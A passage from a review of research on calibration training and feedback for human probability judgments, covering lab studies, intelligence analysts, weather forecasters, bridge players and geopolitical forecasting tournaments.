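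It makes sense that discrimination feedback failed, because someone told that they are poor at separating likely winners from unlikely ones still doesn't know which team will win. Niu and Harvey (2022) point out in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* that the experiment had no group without feedback. It can therefore show that calibration feedback worked better than outcome feedback, but not how much people would have changed through practice alone.

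Önkal and Muradoğlu found a similar advantage in a harder task. Each week for four weeks, 68 business students in Ankara forecast the price changes of 34 stocks on the Istanbul exchange. For each stock, they divided 100% among six ranges, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. All received the latest closing prices marked on charts. Some also saw the actual price change next to their own probabilities. A performance-feedback group received all this plus their Brier scores. They also saw, for each range, how their average probability compared with how often price changes had landed in it.

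| Feedback | Median Brier score, week 1 → week 4 | Forecasts giving more than 60% to a price change above 5%, week 1 → week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing prices | 0.873 → 0.882 | 44% → 19% |
| Price changes next to forecasts | 0.914 → 0.891 | 33% → 18% |
| Performance feedback | 0.887 → 0.818 | 41% → 22% |

These scores add up the errors over all six ranges, so someone who divided the probability equally every time would score 0.833. Only the performance-feedback group improved its overall score significantly. The share of its members who scored better than 0.833 rose from 12% in the first week to 56% in the last.

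All three groups improved on the study's calibration measure, but this doesn't necessarily reflect learning. The measure compares only the average probability given to each range with how often prices landed there, and the market changed during the month. A forecaster who always divided the probability equally would have improved from 0.079 to 0.057. The differences in overall score between the groups in the last week are better evidence, since everyone was forecasting the same stocks. However, they can't show whether the scores or the calibration information helped, because the performance-feedback group received both.

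### Making people work through the feedback

Showing people their calibration does not always work. In Sieck and Arkes (2005), *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, participants played new lawyers and judged whether potential jurors, who were real survey respondents, favored letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and opinion of premarital sex. They could also click to see a statistical formula's prediction, which was right in 74% of the test cases.

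In the second of three experiments, 148 people judged 120 jurors and learned the right answer after each one. Nearly half of them then saw bar charts of their average confidence and their accuracy, and had to say whether they were overconfident. On the next 60 jurors, this group was overconfident by about 6 points and everyone else by 7 or 8, but the difference was not significant.

In the third experiment, with 75 students, the researchers made the feedback harder to ignore. After looking at the chart, students in the feedback group had to enter from memory their average confidence and accuracy, and the direction and size of the correction they needed. The computer did not let them continue until their entries were correct. On the next 60 jurors, the feedback group was overconfident by 6 points, compared with 10 points in the control group.

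The improvement came from higher accuracy, which was 68% among the students who received the feedback and 64% in the control group. Average confidence was 74% in both groups. The students who received the feedback were more accurate because they relied more on the formula. They looked at its prediction for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the control group. In a separate check without the formula, the same feedback lowered average confidence from 75% to 71% and left accuracy about the same. The feedback seems to have made people trust themselves a little less and, when they had a better method available, use it more.

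The students still overrated themselves considerably. Those who had received the enhanced feedback estimated that they had been right in 54% of the cases where they disagreed with the formula, but the true figure was about 20%.

Sieck and Arkes did not compare the plain and enhanced feedback in the same experiment. Participants in the second experiment also received money and outcome feedback, and had the formula from the start. They were less overconfident even without the charts, which left less room for improvement. The extra questions are a plausible reason the third experiment succeeded, but these other differences may also have contributed.

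### Calibration and discrimination respond to different training

Stone and Opel's experiment with art slides gives the clearest evidence that calibration and discrimination are separate skills. Of the 84 students, 29 received graphs of their calibration with individual advice, 30 heard an art history lecture and 25 did an unrelated task. Everyone judged 100 slides beforehand and another 100 afterward. Half the slides were easy and half were hard. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, and the researchers converted this into an answer and a confidence level.

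| Before → after | Calibration graphs and advice | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: accuracy | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Hard slides: discrimination part of Brier | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Easy slides: accuracy | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
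| Easy slides: discrimination part of Brier | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

The graphs and advice reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination, but it increased overconfidence on easy slides and did not reduce it on hard ones. Compared with the untrained group, the fall in overconfidence from the graphs and advice was only just significant on hard slides and not significant on easy ones. The lecture's advantage in discrimination was clear only on hard slides, because the untrained group also improved on the easy ones.

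Students who heard the lecture learned a good deal but overestimated how much. On easy slides, their accuracy rose by 7 points and average confidence by about 14. Teaching does not always have this effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Stone and Opel describe, people studied samples of handwriting to learn to tell European from American. They got 71% of the test items right, compared with 51% for untrained people, and were better calibrated.

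Stone and Opel offer two explanations for the contrast. First, the handwriting samples may have improved calibration scores only by making the questions easier, which tends to reduce overconfidence. Second, the lecture presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules, so students may have expected to get nearly everything right. People who studied handwriting had to find the rules themselves and had less reason to expect such high scores.

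Sharp, Cutler and Penrod reported the opposite pattern in 1988, when they found that personal performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Their participants answered open general-knowledge questions, and the researchers excluded the more than one-third that went unanswered. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback led people to use a wider variety of probabilities. With few answers per person, this can raise a discrimination score even if people are no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

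### When outcomes alone are enough

Outcome feedback had no effect in Fischer's experiment and did not improve calibration in Martin and Mandel's. It also failed in Sieck and Arkes's first experiment, in which 114 students judged 120 jurors with or without learning the answers. When the students then judged 60 more jurors, those without the formula were overconfident by 13 points if they had received feedback and by 15 if they had not. Those with the formula were overconfident by 11 and 12 points, respectively.

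The students did learn something about their overall accuracy. At the end, those with the formula estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with it, and the average estimate was 61% without outcome feedback and 49% with it. People can evidently learn that they are wrong more often than they thought and still be just as confident about the next case. Sieck and Arkes suggest that when students consider an individual juror, they think of a convincing theory of their own, for example about how a very religious person who never drinks would feel about assisted suicide, and that overall feedback does little to weaken it.

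Niu and Harvey obtained a better result. For each of 20 unnamed countries, participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure and stated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. The analysis of the first experiment included 87 people. Half the participants learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and nobody received feedback on the last ten.

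| | Outcome feedback in first half | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, first half → second half | 49% → 47% | 56% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, first half → second half | 24 → 24 points | 29 → 38 points |
| Brier score, first half → second half | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.36 |

The groups differed significantly in overconfidence only in the second half, mainly because people without feedback became more overconfident as they went on. Feedback seems to have prevented this increase rather than corrected the original bias. Its effect continued after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and were not just trying harder while someone was checking their answers. But only an instruction page separated the two halves, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for weeks. Both groups also did worse than they would have by saying 50% every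 time, which scores 0.25.

A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often participants received feedback. Those who received any feedback were 4 or 5 points less overconfident than those who received none, but feedback after every forecast was no better than feedback after every fifth.

### Why the results conflict

Whether outcome feedback helps may depend on the kind of question. Niu and Harvey reviewed earlier experiments and found that it had usually helped when all the questions were about the same subject, and had usually failed when they were mixed general-knowledge questions. In a 1996 study by Subbotin, for example, outcome feedback reduced underconfidence when people compared the sizes of countries or cities, but had no effect on questions about unrelated subjects. This pattern is reasonable, because people can learn about the same skill from each result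 when the questions are similar. But outcome feedback also failed when Martin and Mandel asked only about city populations and when Sieck and Arkes asked only about jurors.

Stone and Opel propose that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence when it shows people how badly they are doing. They cite a 1987 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who were told the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In an experiment by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing well.

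This idea fits the inflation forecasts. People without feedback expected more than half of their forecasts to be within the 20% margin, but only about a quarter were, so a few outcomes were enough to surprise them. Sieck and Arkes's students were right about 61% of the time, with average confidence of about 76%. Even a learner who kept a careful tally would need about 40 cases to detect a gap of that size. The students saw 120 cases, so they had enough information, but most of the results confirmed their judgments.

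Starting bias and difficulty limit what feedback can achieve. Stone and Opel's calibration feedback lowered students' average confidence by about 6 points on hard slides and 4 on easy ones. This helped on the hard slides, where students had been overconfident by 19 points. On the easy slides, they had been overconfident by only 4 points and ended up slightly underconfident. A study that uses only hard questions may report a gain from advice that would do harm on easier ones.

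The amount of feedback seems to matter less than whether people absorb it. Benson and Önkal's subjects improved in a single step, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that most of the benefit came from one intensive session. Giving Niu and Harvey's forecasters more outcomes did not help them. Still, brief training may not be enough to produce lasting change. *Developing expert political judgment* criticizes earlier experiments for using students with little motivation, training people for often only 10 to 15 minutes, and giving them few chances to practice and take further tests. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay likewise argue that feedback, despite its poor record, should improve calibration under favorable conditions.

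### Milder numbers or better judgment?

Much of the improvement in these experiments came from people avoiding extreme numbers. Among Stone and Opel's students, those who heard the lecture or received no training used 0% and 100% more than any other number. Those who received calibration feedback rarely used either, and most of their judgments were between 30% and 70%, as the experimenters had advised. On hard slides, their judgments at any given number were only slightly better calibrated than those of the other groups.

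Benson and Önkal also found that subjects given any kind of performance feedback switched from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.73, to one-digit ones, such as 0.7. Those given calibration or discrimination feedback used fewer different probabilities as well. In the stock-price experiment, all three groups stopped giving high probabilities to large price changes, but only the performance-feedback group improved its overall score.

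Avoiding extreme claims helps if they are often wrong. In Stone and Opel's experiment, the Brier score on hard slides improved from 0.293 to 0.259 after calibration feedback, but only from 0.286 to 0.273 without training. Even so, 0.259 is worse than the 0.25 the students would have scored by saying 50% every time.

A fall in overconfidence is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose Ben, the overconfident member of the quiz team, lowers his confidence levels from 90% and 70% to 70% and 50%. His overconfidence disappears and his Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. If he instead copies Ada and says 60% for everything, his overconfidence also disappears, but so does his discrimination, and his score improves only to 0.24. The two changes would look equally successful in a study that reported only overconfidence.

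Neither change means that Ben has learned to recognize when he is likely to be wrong. If he keeps subtracting 20 points on an easier quiz, he could become underconfident. Niu and Harvey found evidence of this kind of uniform shift. Feedback reduced overconfidence by a similar amount for countries that were easy to forecast and countries that were hard, so people were still much more overconfident about the hard ones.

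### What happened to accuracy

Calibration feedback had little visible effect on accuracy unless people also had a better method available. In Stone and Opel's experiment, accuracy on hard slides rose by about 2 points whether people received calibration feedback or no training. When Sieck and Arkes tested people without the formula, accuracy was 58% with enhanced feedback and 56% without it. Experiments of this size could easily miss a small effect, however. In Sieck and Arkes's third experiment, a difference in accuracy of less than about 3 points would not have been statistically significant because individual results varied so much.

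Outcome feedback changed the inflation forecasts themselves, but did not clearly improve them. People tend to forecast inflation that is too high, and in the first experiment feedback reduced this bias from 0.38 to 0.22 percentage points. It also made the forecasts more erratic, and the average error was 0.88 points with or without feedback. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the outcomes made inflation look more volatile, and people then tried to imitate this volatility in their forecasts.

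These experiments also can't show whether a confidence score would lead people to give worse answers on purpose. When there are two options and confidence must be at least 50%, a deliberately wrong answer never improves the expected score. Suppose someone thinks a juror is 70% likely to favor assisted suicide. Answering "favors" with 70% confidence has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. Answering "opposes" has an expected penalty of at least 0.25, because the lowest confidence they can state is 50%.

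Participants in the inflation task could have gamed the Brier score, because they made their own forecasts and could state any confidence from 0 to 100%. Someone who predicted inflation of 500% and stated 0% confidence that the forecast was close would have received a perfect score. But Niu and Harvey paid a bonus for accurate forecasts and nothing for the confidence score, so participants had no reason to do this.

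## Whether people's calibration training carries over to new tasks

Calibration training only partly carries over to new tasks. In the most intensive experiment, people improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial course became better calibrated on one kind of question but more underconfident on another. People seem mainly to learn to state lower confidence, which helps only on tasks where they were already overconfident.

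### Lower confidence and better self-monitoring

Training can reduce overconfidence by leading trainees to lower all their confidence ratings, or by improving their self-monitoring, the ability to judge how likely each answer is to be right. Either change can remove overconfidence on the training task. The two changes have different effects on a new task, because someone who monitors their own knowledge well will raise their confidence when it is too low.

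Suppose Faye and Greg take a course that leads both of them to state 10 points less confidence on every question:

| | Faye | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence, before → after | 80% → 70% | 70% → 60% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, before → after | +10 → 0 points | −10 → −20 points |
| Expected Brier score, before → after | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.17 → 0.20 |

The shift corrects Faye's error but doubles Greg's. Greg's score worsens by 0.03, three times as much as Faye's improves. With better self-monitoring, Greg would have said 80% and scored 0.16. The two columns could also describe one person who trains on hard questions and then moves to easier ones.

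A correction learned on hard questions could make people's calibration worse on easy ones. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, gave 150 students 20 open questions from Trivial Pursuit. Students with hard questions got 21% right and were overconfident by 7.5 points, while students with easy questions got 79% right and were underconfident by about 11 points. Hearing the correct answer after each question made no significant difference. If people had been trained on the hard questions to lower their confidence by 7.5 points, and had done the same on the easy ones, they would have been underconfident by about 19 points.

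Shifting every confidence rating by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, so a rise in AUROC after training would be a sign of better self-monitoring. But most studies of transfer have relied on overconfidence and calibration scores instead.

### Eleven sessions of practice

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested how much intensive practice could improve people's calibration. In their first experiment, participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, making 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions. As Stone and Opel describe, participants received a personal report after each session, with a graph of their calibration and figures for their Brier score, calibration and overconfidence. They then discussed it with the experimenters for 5 to 10 minutes.

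Training improved calibration on the questions that people practiced. In *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), the 12 participants' overconfidence on questions of similar difficulty to their own fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, and the calibration part of their Brier score fell from 0.015 to 0.005. Almost all of this improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and the other ten sessions added little. Discrimination did not improve. A second experiment, with only three training sessions, produced the same pattern.

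About a third of the participants were already quite well calibrated on some tasks before training. They had little to gain, and learning to lower their probabilities could have made their calibration worse.

Transfer was limited in both experiments. Koriat and colleagues report that the training did not carry over to tasks with the same response format but different content. This is surprising if people had learned a simple correction, since subtracting a few points is as easy on one subject as on another. Participants may not have thought to apply the correction to unfamiliar material, or they may have applied it to questions where they were not overconfident. Koriat and colleagues conclude that trouble turning feelings of doubt into numbers is only part of the problem, and that people may also misjudge the evidence for their answers.

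Pulford and Colman criticize the first experiment for using only 12 participants, all acquaintances of the experimenters, and for giving statistical feedback that people never receive in everyday life. With so few participants, the experiment could show that one large session of feedback helps, but not precisely how much of the benefit transfers. They also note that Adams and Adams reported in 1961 that calibration feedback carried over to some related tasks, so the first experiment was not the only one to find partial transfer.

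### The same people months later

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained 24 people across the two experiments and later invited them back for another test. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) compared 15 of them with 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were psychologists and research assistants who had read the research on overconfidence. Trainees who had done 11 sessions returned after a year, and those who had done three returned after three to six months.

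Everyone answered 500 two-option questions about populations, distances between cities and the order of historical events. Beforehand, the researchers classed half the questions as easy and half as hard by comparing the two numbers behind each question. For example, a question was classed as easy if one city had ten times the population of the other.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
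| Accuracy | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Overconfidence (points) | +6 | −3 | −7 |
| Calibration part of Brier | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Share of answers given 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained participants were significantly better calibrated than either of the other groups, and they claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained participants. The training's effect on the numbers people used therefore seems to have lasted for months.

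In the last row, however, trained people scored no better than untrained people on sensitivity, which is the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in accuracy. A score of 0.30 means that when accuracy was 10 points higher, confidence was only 3 points higher. Trained people had apparently learned to state lower confidence without learning to notice when questions became easier.

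Lichtenstein and Fischhoff recognized that this undermined the trained group's apparent success. The new test happened to be about as hard for trained participants as their last training round (they got 68% right, compared with 67%), so the correction they had learned suited it. From the results on the easy and hard halves, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that trained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 63% right, and untrained people on one where they got about 78% right, so the training would make calibration worse on an easy enough test.

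The comparison also has weaknesses as evidence that training lasts. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the untrained participants came from a state employment office. The researchers also asked the trained participants and the experts, but not the untrained participants, to be as well calibrated as possible, so the trained participants might have done better partly because they were aiming for good calibration.

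All eight experts were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The experts were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, but they also knew more of the answers, and there is no record of how they performed before they read the research. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on the research program, calls the experts' lower confidence a technical correction. It argues that greater sensitivity requires a change in how people think, not just in the numbers they give.

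### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Four decades later, Kelly and Mandel found much clearer evidence of a general shift towards lower confidence (*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, 2024). They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after Calibrated Probability Assessments, an online course sold by Hubbard Decision Research. One participating agency already used the course and wanted to know whether it worked.

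The course usually takes three to four hours. Trainees take six tests with 200 general-knowledge questions in all, and after each test they see which answers were right and how their results compare with their stated confidence. They also learn two techniques. In the "equivalent bet", they imagine choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if their answer is right and a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. They should raise their confidence if they prefer the bet and lower it if they prefer the wheel. In a "premortem", they assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust their estimate.

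Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts on the populations of large cities, using the same two formats as the course. In 20 true-or-false questions, analysts judged statements about which of two cities was larger and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. In another 20, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They typically took one test a week before the course and another a day after it. The second test used different questions, which the researchers had matched to the first set using results from an earlier experiment.

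| | Population ranges | True-or-false questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | Overconfident | Underconfident |
| After the course | Less overconfident (effect size 1.17) | More underconfident (effect size 0.37) |
| Size of the calibration error | Much smaller (effect size 1.05) | Slightly larger, but not significantly (effect size 0.22) |

The effect sizes are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. By this measure, the improvement in ranges was large and the increase in underconfidence fairly small. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 80% to 76%, which was not quite significant. A fall in accuracy would normally reduce underconfidence, but underconfidence grew, so average confidence must have dropped by more than 4 percentage points.

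After the course, the analysts were still overconfident about their ranges but underconfident about their true-or-false answers. These errors nearly canceled out in the average across the two tasks, so the drop in average overconfidence from 21 points to 1 overstates the improvement. When Kelly and Mandel ignored the direction of the errors, the average error fell from 33 points to 19.

### Why Kelly and Mandel infer a shift

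Kelly and Mandel's main argument is that better self-monitoring would have made the analysts less confident about their ranges and more confident about their true-or-false answers, but the analysts became less confident about both. In *Categorical Confidence* (1983), Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein had warned that people who learn from a hard task that they are overconfident might become too cautious on an easy one.

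The content of the course makes this explanation more plausible. Trainees heard several times that they would probably be overconfident, and the tables they saw showed two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. The equivalent bet can raise or lower confidence, but the premortem involves looking only for reasons to doubt an answer. Trainees were also told to start with extremely wide ranges, which would widen the ranges even of people who had not been overconfident.

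Kelly and Mandel's second argument is that analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The correlation between the gains was −0.06, although both tasks drew on knowledge of city populations. Kelly and Mandel would have expected a positive correlation if the course had strengthened a general skill.

This second argument is weak. Each analyst answered only 20 questions of each kind per test, and even if an analyst's true accuracy stayed at 78%, chance would typically change the measured accuracy by about 13 points from one test to the next. Noise of this size could easily hide a real correlation. The changes in overconfidence on the two tasks were also uncorrelated (−0.10). If each analyst had picked up a general habit of stating lower confidence, some more strongly than others, those changes should have been positively correlated. The lack of correlation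 therefore doesn't favor a general shift over better self-monitoring.

Kelly and Mandel's measures also can't rule out some improvement in self-monitoring. Kelly and Mandel compared each analyst's average confidence with overall accuracy, but did not report whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after the course. An analyst could have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones while also becoming too cautious overall.

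### What a control group would add

All 70 analysts took the course, so the study cannot separate the effects of the course from those of taking a second test. An analyst who had struggled to guess 20 city populations might have given wider ranges the next time without any training. Analysts might also have felt less sure of their answers on the second test because they put less effort into it or found its true-or-false questions harder than expected.

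These explanations are not very convincing for the ranges, where the change was large and matched what the course had taught. They are more plausible for the true-or-false questions, where the change was much smaller. A control group that took both tests without the course would show how much confidence falls from repetition alone. Also, most analysts took the second test within a few days of the course, so the study did not test how long the effects last.

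The results might be different for other people. Kelly and Mandel point out that earlier research had found Canadian intelligence analysts underconfident in their forecasts, and that true-or-false questions resemble those forecasts more than ranges do. A group that was overconfident on both tasks could have improved on both after the same course. Kelly and Mandel advise organizations to check whether their staff are overconfident or underconfident before choosing a course.

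### A football season after half an hour of training

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested transfer more directly by having business students train on general material and then forecast football games. They found that the more challenging version of the training improved Brier scores as well as calibration, which they take as a sign that general training can carry over to a specific subject without an expert instructor.

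Their analysis used coarsened exact matching, which Iacus, King and Porro described in 2012. Researchers divide background characteristics into broad categories, such as age bands, and compare people who received different training only if they fall into the same categories. They leave out anyone without a match. This removes differences between the groups in the characteristics the researchers measured, but not in those they didn't measure, which might include how seriously students took the exercise.

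Each student also made only 52 forecasts, which is too few to measure one person's calibration precisely. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the standard error of their measured accuracy is more than 6 percentage points, so a modest effect can be detected only by averaging over many students. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and say that further studies need to establish how the app works.

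Even if the effect is real, it could be a shift towards lower confidence like Faye's, since the students were forecasting a sport in which many results are hard to predict. A second set of forecasts on which the same students tended to be underconfident would have helped show whether they had become better calibrated or only less confident.

Martin and Mandel's training failed even without a change of topic, and they regard this as a reason to question how far earlier successes generalize. Studies usually find that performance feedback helps, but Kelly and Mandel cite as an exception a 2023 study in which Doussau and colleagues used feedback to train people to predict the results of cancer trials.

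### Changing how people judge an answer

If feedback mostly changes the numbers people state, better self-monitoring may require a different kind of training. Koriat and colleagues asked people to examine the evidence more carefully. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-option questions as usual, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each option.

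| | Normal instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 67% |
| Average confidence | 72% | 70% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 3 |
| Calibration part of Brier | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Discrimination part of Brier | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

People's calibration improved about as much without feedback as it had after the 11 training sessions. The discrimination part of the score doubled, as it should with better self-monitoring, but the difference was not statistically significant.

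In a second experiment, people who wrote down one reason against their chosen answer became better calibrated, with the calibration part of their score falling from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing down one reason in favor had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. This suggests that people become overconfident partly because they neglect evidence against their chosen answer.

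Fischhoff and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people asked for reasons against an answer may think the experimenter wants less confidence. The premortem in the analysts' course includes a similar request, and could have the same effect on people who are already too cautious. Koriat and colleagues tested people only while they were writing down reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep doing this on their own.

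To avoid hinting at the direction of the error, Fischhoff and colleagues had 175 people sort 50 questions into three to six piles by how sure they were of their answers. People could move questions between piles until satisfied, then gave each pile a probability. Sorting made each person compare how sure they were of different answers, which should have helped if they normally ignored useful feelings of doubt.

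It made almost no difference. People were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, about as much as others who had answered the same questions in the usual way. They claimed certainty less often, but about 20% of the answers they were certain of were still wrong. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment in groups of about five, with an experimenter there to answer questions, and the overconfidence again largely persisted.

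Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions in both the training and the test afterward. If people who train on hard questions become underconfident on easy ones, they have probably learned only to state lower confidence. If their confidence rises on the easy questions by about as much as their accuracy does, they have learned to judge what they know.

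## Field evidence from weather forecasters and forecasting tournaments

People who make forecasts for a living, or in tournaments that last for months, are often better calibrated than people in laboratory experiments. In the late 1960s, American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain differed from its actual frequency by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points. Volunteers in a large geopolitical tournament were overconfident by 2 or 3 points. In a randomized experiment within the tournament, an hour of training reduced this overconfidence. The experiment could not test whether seeing scores also helped, because every forecaster saw them.

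### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters graded their own certainty long before psychologists studied calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1906 report by Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, on 1,951 predictions. The predictions Cooke marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for those marked as normally probable and 78.7% for those marked "doubtful". These figures are evidence of discrimination rather than calibration, because Cooke's marks were not probabilities.

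American forecasters were not especially well calibrated when they began to use probabilities. In 1951 Williams asked eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City to put a probability on each 12-hour forecast of rain or snow. Over 1,095 forecasts, their probabilities were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this was natural hedging, since the public is more forgiving when predicted rain doesn't come than when rain comes without warning. Root's 1962 study of 4,138 forecasts found instead that low probabilities were too low and high ones too high.

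The Weather Bureau's own forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968 were much better calibrated than the earlier forecasts. Lichtenstein and colleagues show a quarter of these data, with more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three time periods. The average gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain was 3 percentage points for the period immediately after the forecast and 5 for the most distant period. Murphy thought forecasters had improved because they had more experience with probabilities. He also noted that these forecasts were made on the job, while some of the earlier data came from experiments.

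Some evidence supports the second point. In a later experiment by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle again gave probabilities of rain that were too high. Two other forecasters were overconfident when they estimated the chance that the next day's high temperature would be within a few degrees of their best guess. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) nevertheless concluded from American programs that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

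Calibration figures also depend on how the event is defined. In a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether forecasters had meant "precipitation" to include a trace of less than 0.01 inches. Their six-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they did not. Their 12-hour forecasts were too low if traces counted and well calibrated if they did not.

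We can't tell how much feedback contributed to the improvement between 1951 and 1968, because the studies covered different forecasters in different places. Murphy and Daan (1984), in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, examined feedback more directly in an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands, comparing the first and second years of probability forecasting. They found that calibration feedback was effective, but the forecasters also had another year of experience by then, so the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of experience.

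### Bridge players

Bridge players also judge chances repeatedly and soon learn the outcome. The pair that wins the bidding commits to taking a certain number of tricks, called the contract. Keren (1987), in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. The experts had more practice, but they may also have had more talent, so the comparison can't show that practice made the difference.

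Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. The players made 2,318 predictions and were poorly calibrated. Contracts they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time, while those they considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time.

The study also tested payment by score. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen participants received 100 złoty each, about €23. At the other two, the three chosen participants received between 0 and 200 złoty, depending on their average Brier score. The payment rule made no detectable difference, but the test was weak. Players at the second pair of tournaments each had about an 8% chance of being chosen, and the organizers told them only that the prize depended on accuracy. The organizers also gave players no scores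 to learn from during the tournament.

Unlike weather forecasters, bridge players could cheat by predicting that a contract will fail and then playing badly to make it fail. Krawczyk and Wilamowski thought this very unlikely, because players want to win, and losing on purpose would anger their partners and damage their reputations. The temptation would be greater if the prize for accurate predictions were worth more than winning.

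People can remain overconfident about their own play even when they regularly learn their results. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned them afterward. Their predictions were overconfident, even though the players knew how skilled they were compared with others and remembered their past results without bias. Because they predicted results rather than giving probabilities, the study is only indirect evidence about calibration.

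### How the Good Judgment tournaments worked

Forecasting tournaments that began in 2011 provide randomized field evidence. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, asked five university-based teams to forecast world events and graded their forecasts by the Brier score. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. After two years, its forecasts were so much better than the other four teams' that IARPA stopped funding those teams.

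Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of these volunteers made over three years. The 344 questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. IARPA tried to avoid events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. Forecasters gave a probability for each possible outcome and could revise their forecasts until the question closed.

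The Project randomly assigned these forecasters to receive training or no training, and to work alone or in online teams of about 15. It gave everyone Brier scores once ten questions had closed, and updated the scores each time another question closed. Everyone also saw a leaderboard, which can in theory encourage exaggerated forecasts. The Project paid participants $150 or $250 a year, regardless of their scores.

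The training took no more than an hour, and forecasters completed it online before making any forecasts. It advised them to start with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in similar circumstances, to average several estimates, and to use statistical models where appropriate. It also covered the difference between calibration and discrimination, and the risks of overconfidence and excessive caution. In a quiz, forecasters stated their confidence in each answer and then received feedback on their accuracy. From the third year, the training included advice on political science.

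### What training did to Brier scores

Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together had all improved accuracy in the first two years. *Developing expert political judgment* extended the analysis of training to four years, for people who worked alone:

| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score from training |
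|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

All four differences were statistically significant but modest in absolute terms. Untrained forecasters in the first year had an average score of about 0.21 on the modern scale, so a 10% improvement is about 0.02.

These figures cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who reached that number, the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Forecasters also chose their own questions, and in the third year the training included advice to choose subjects where they had an advantage. The analysis adjusted for each question's difficulty, but this doesn't remove the benefit of choosing questions that suit one's knowledge.

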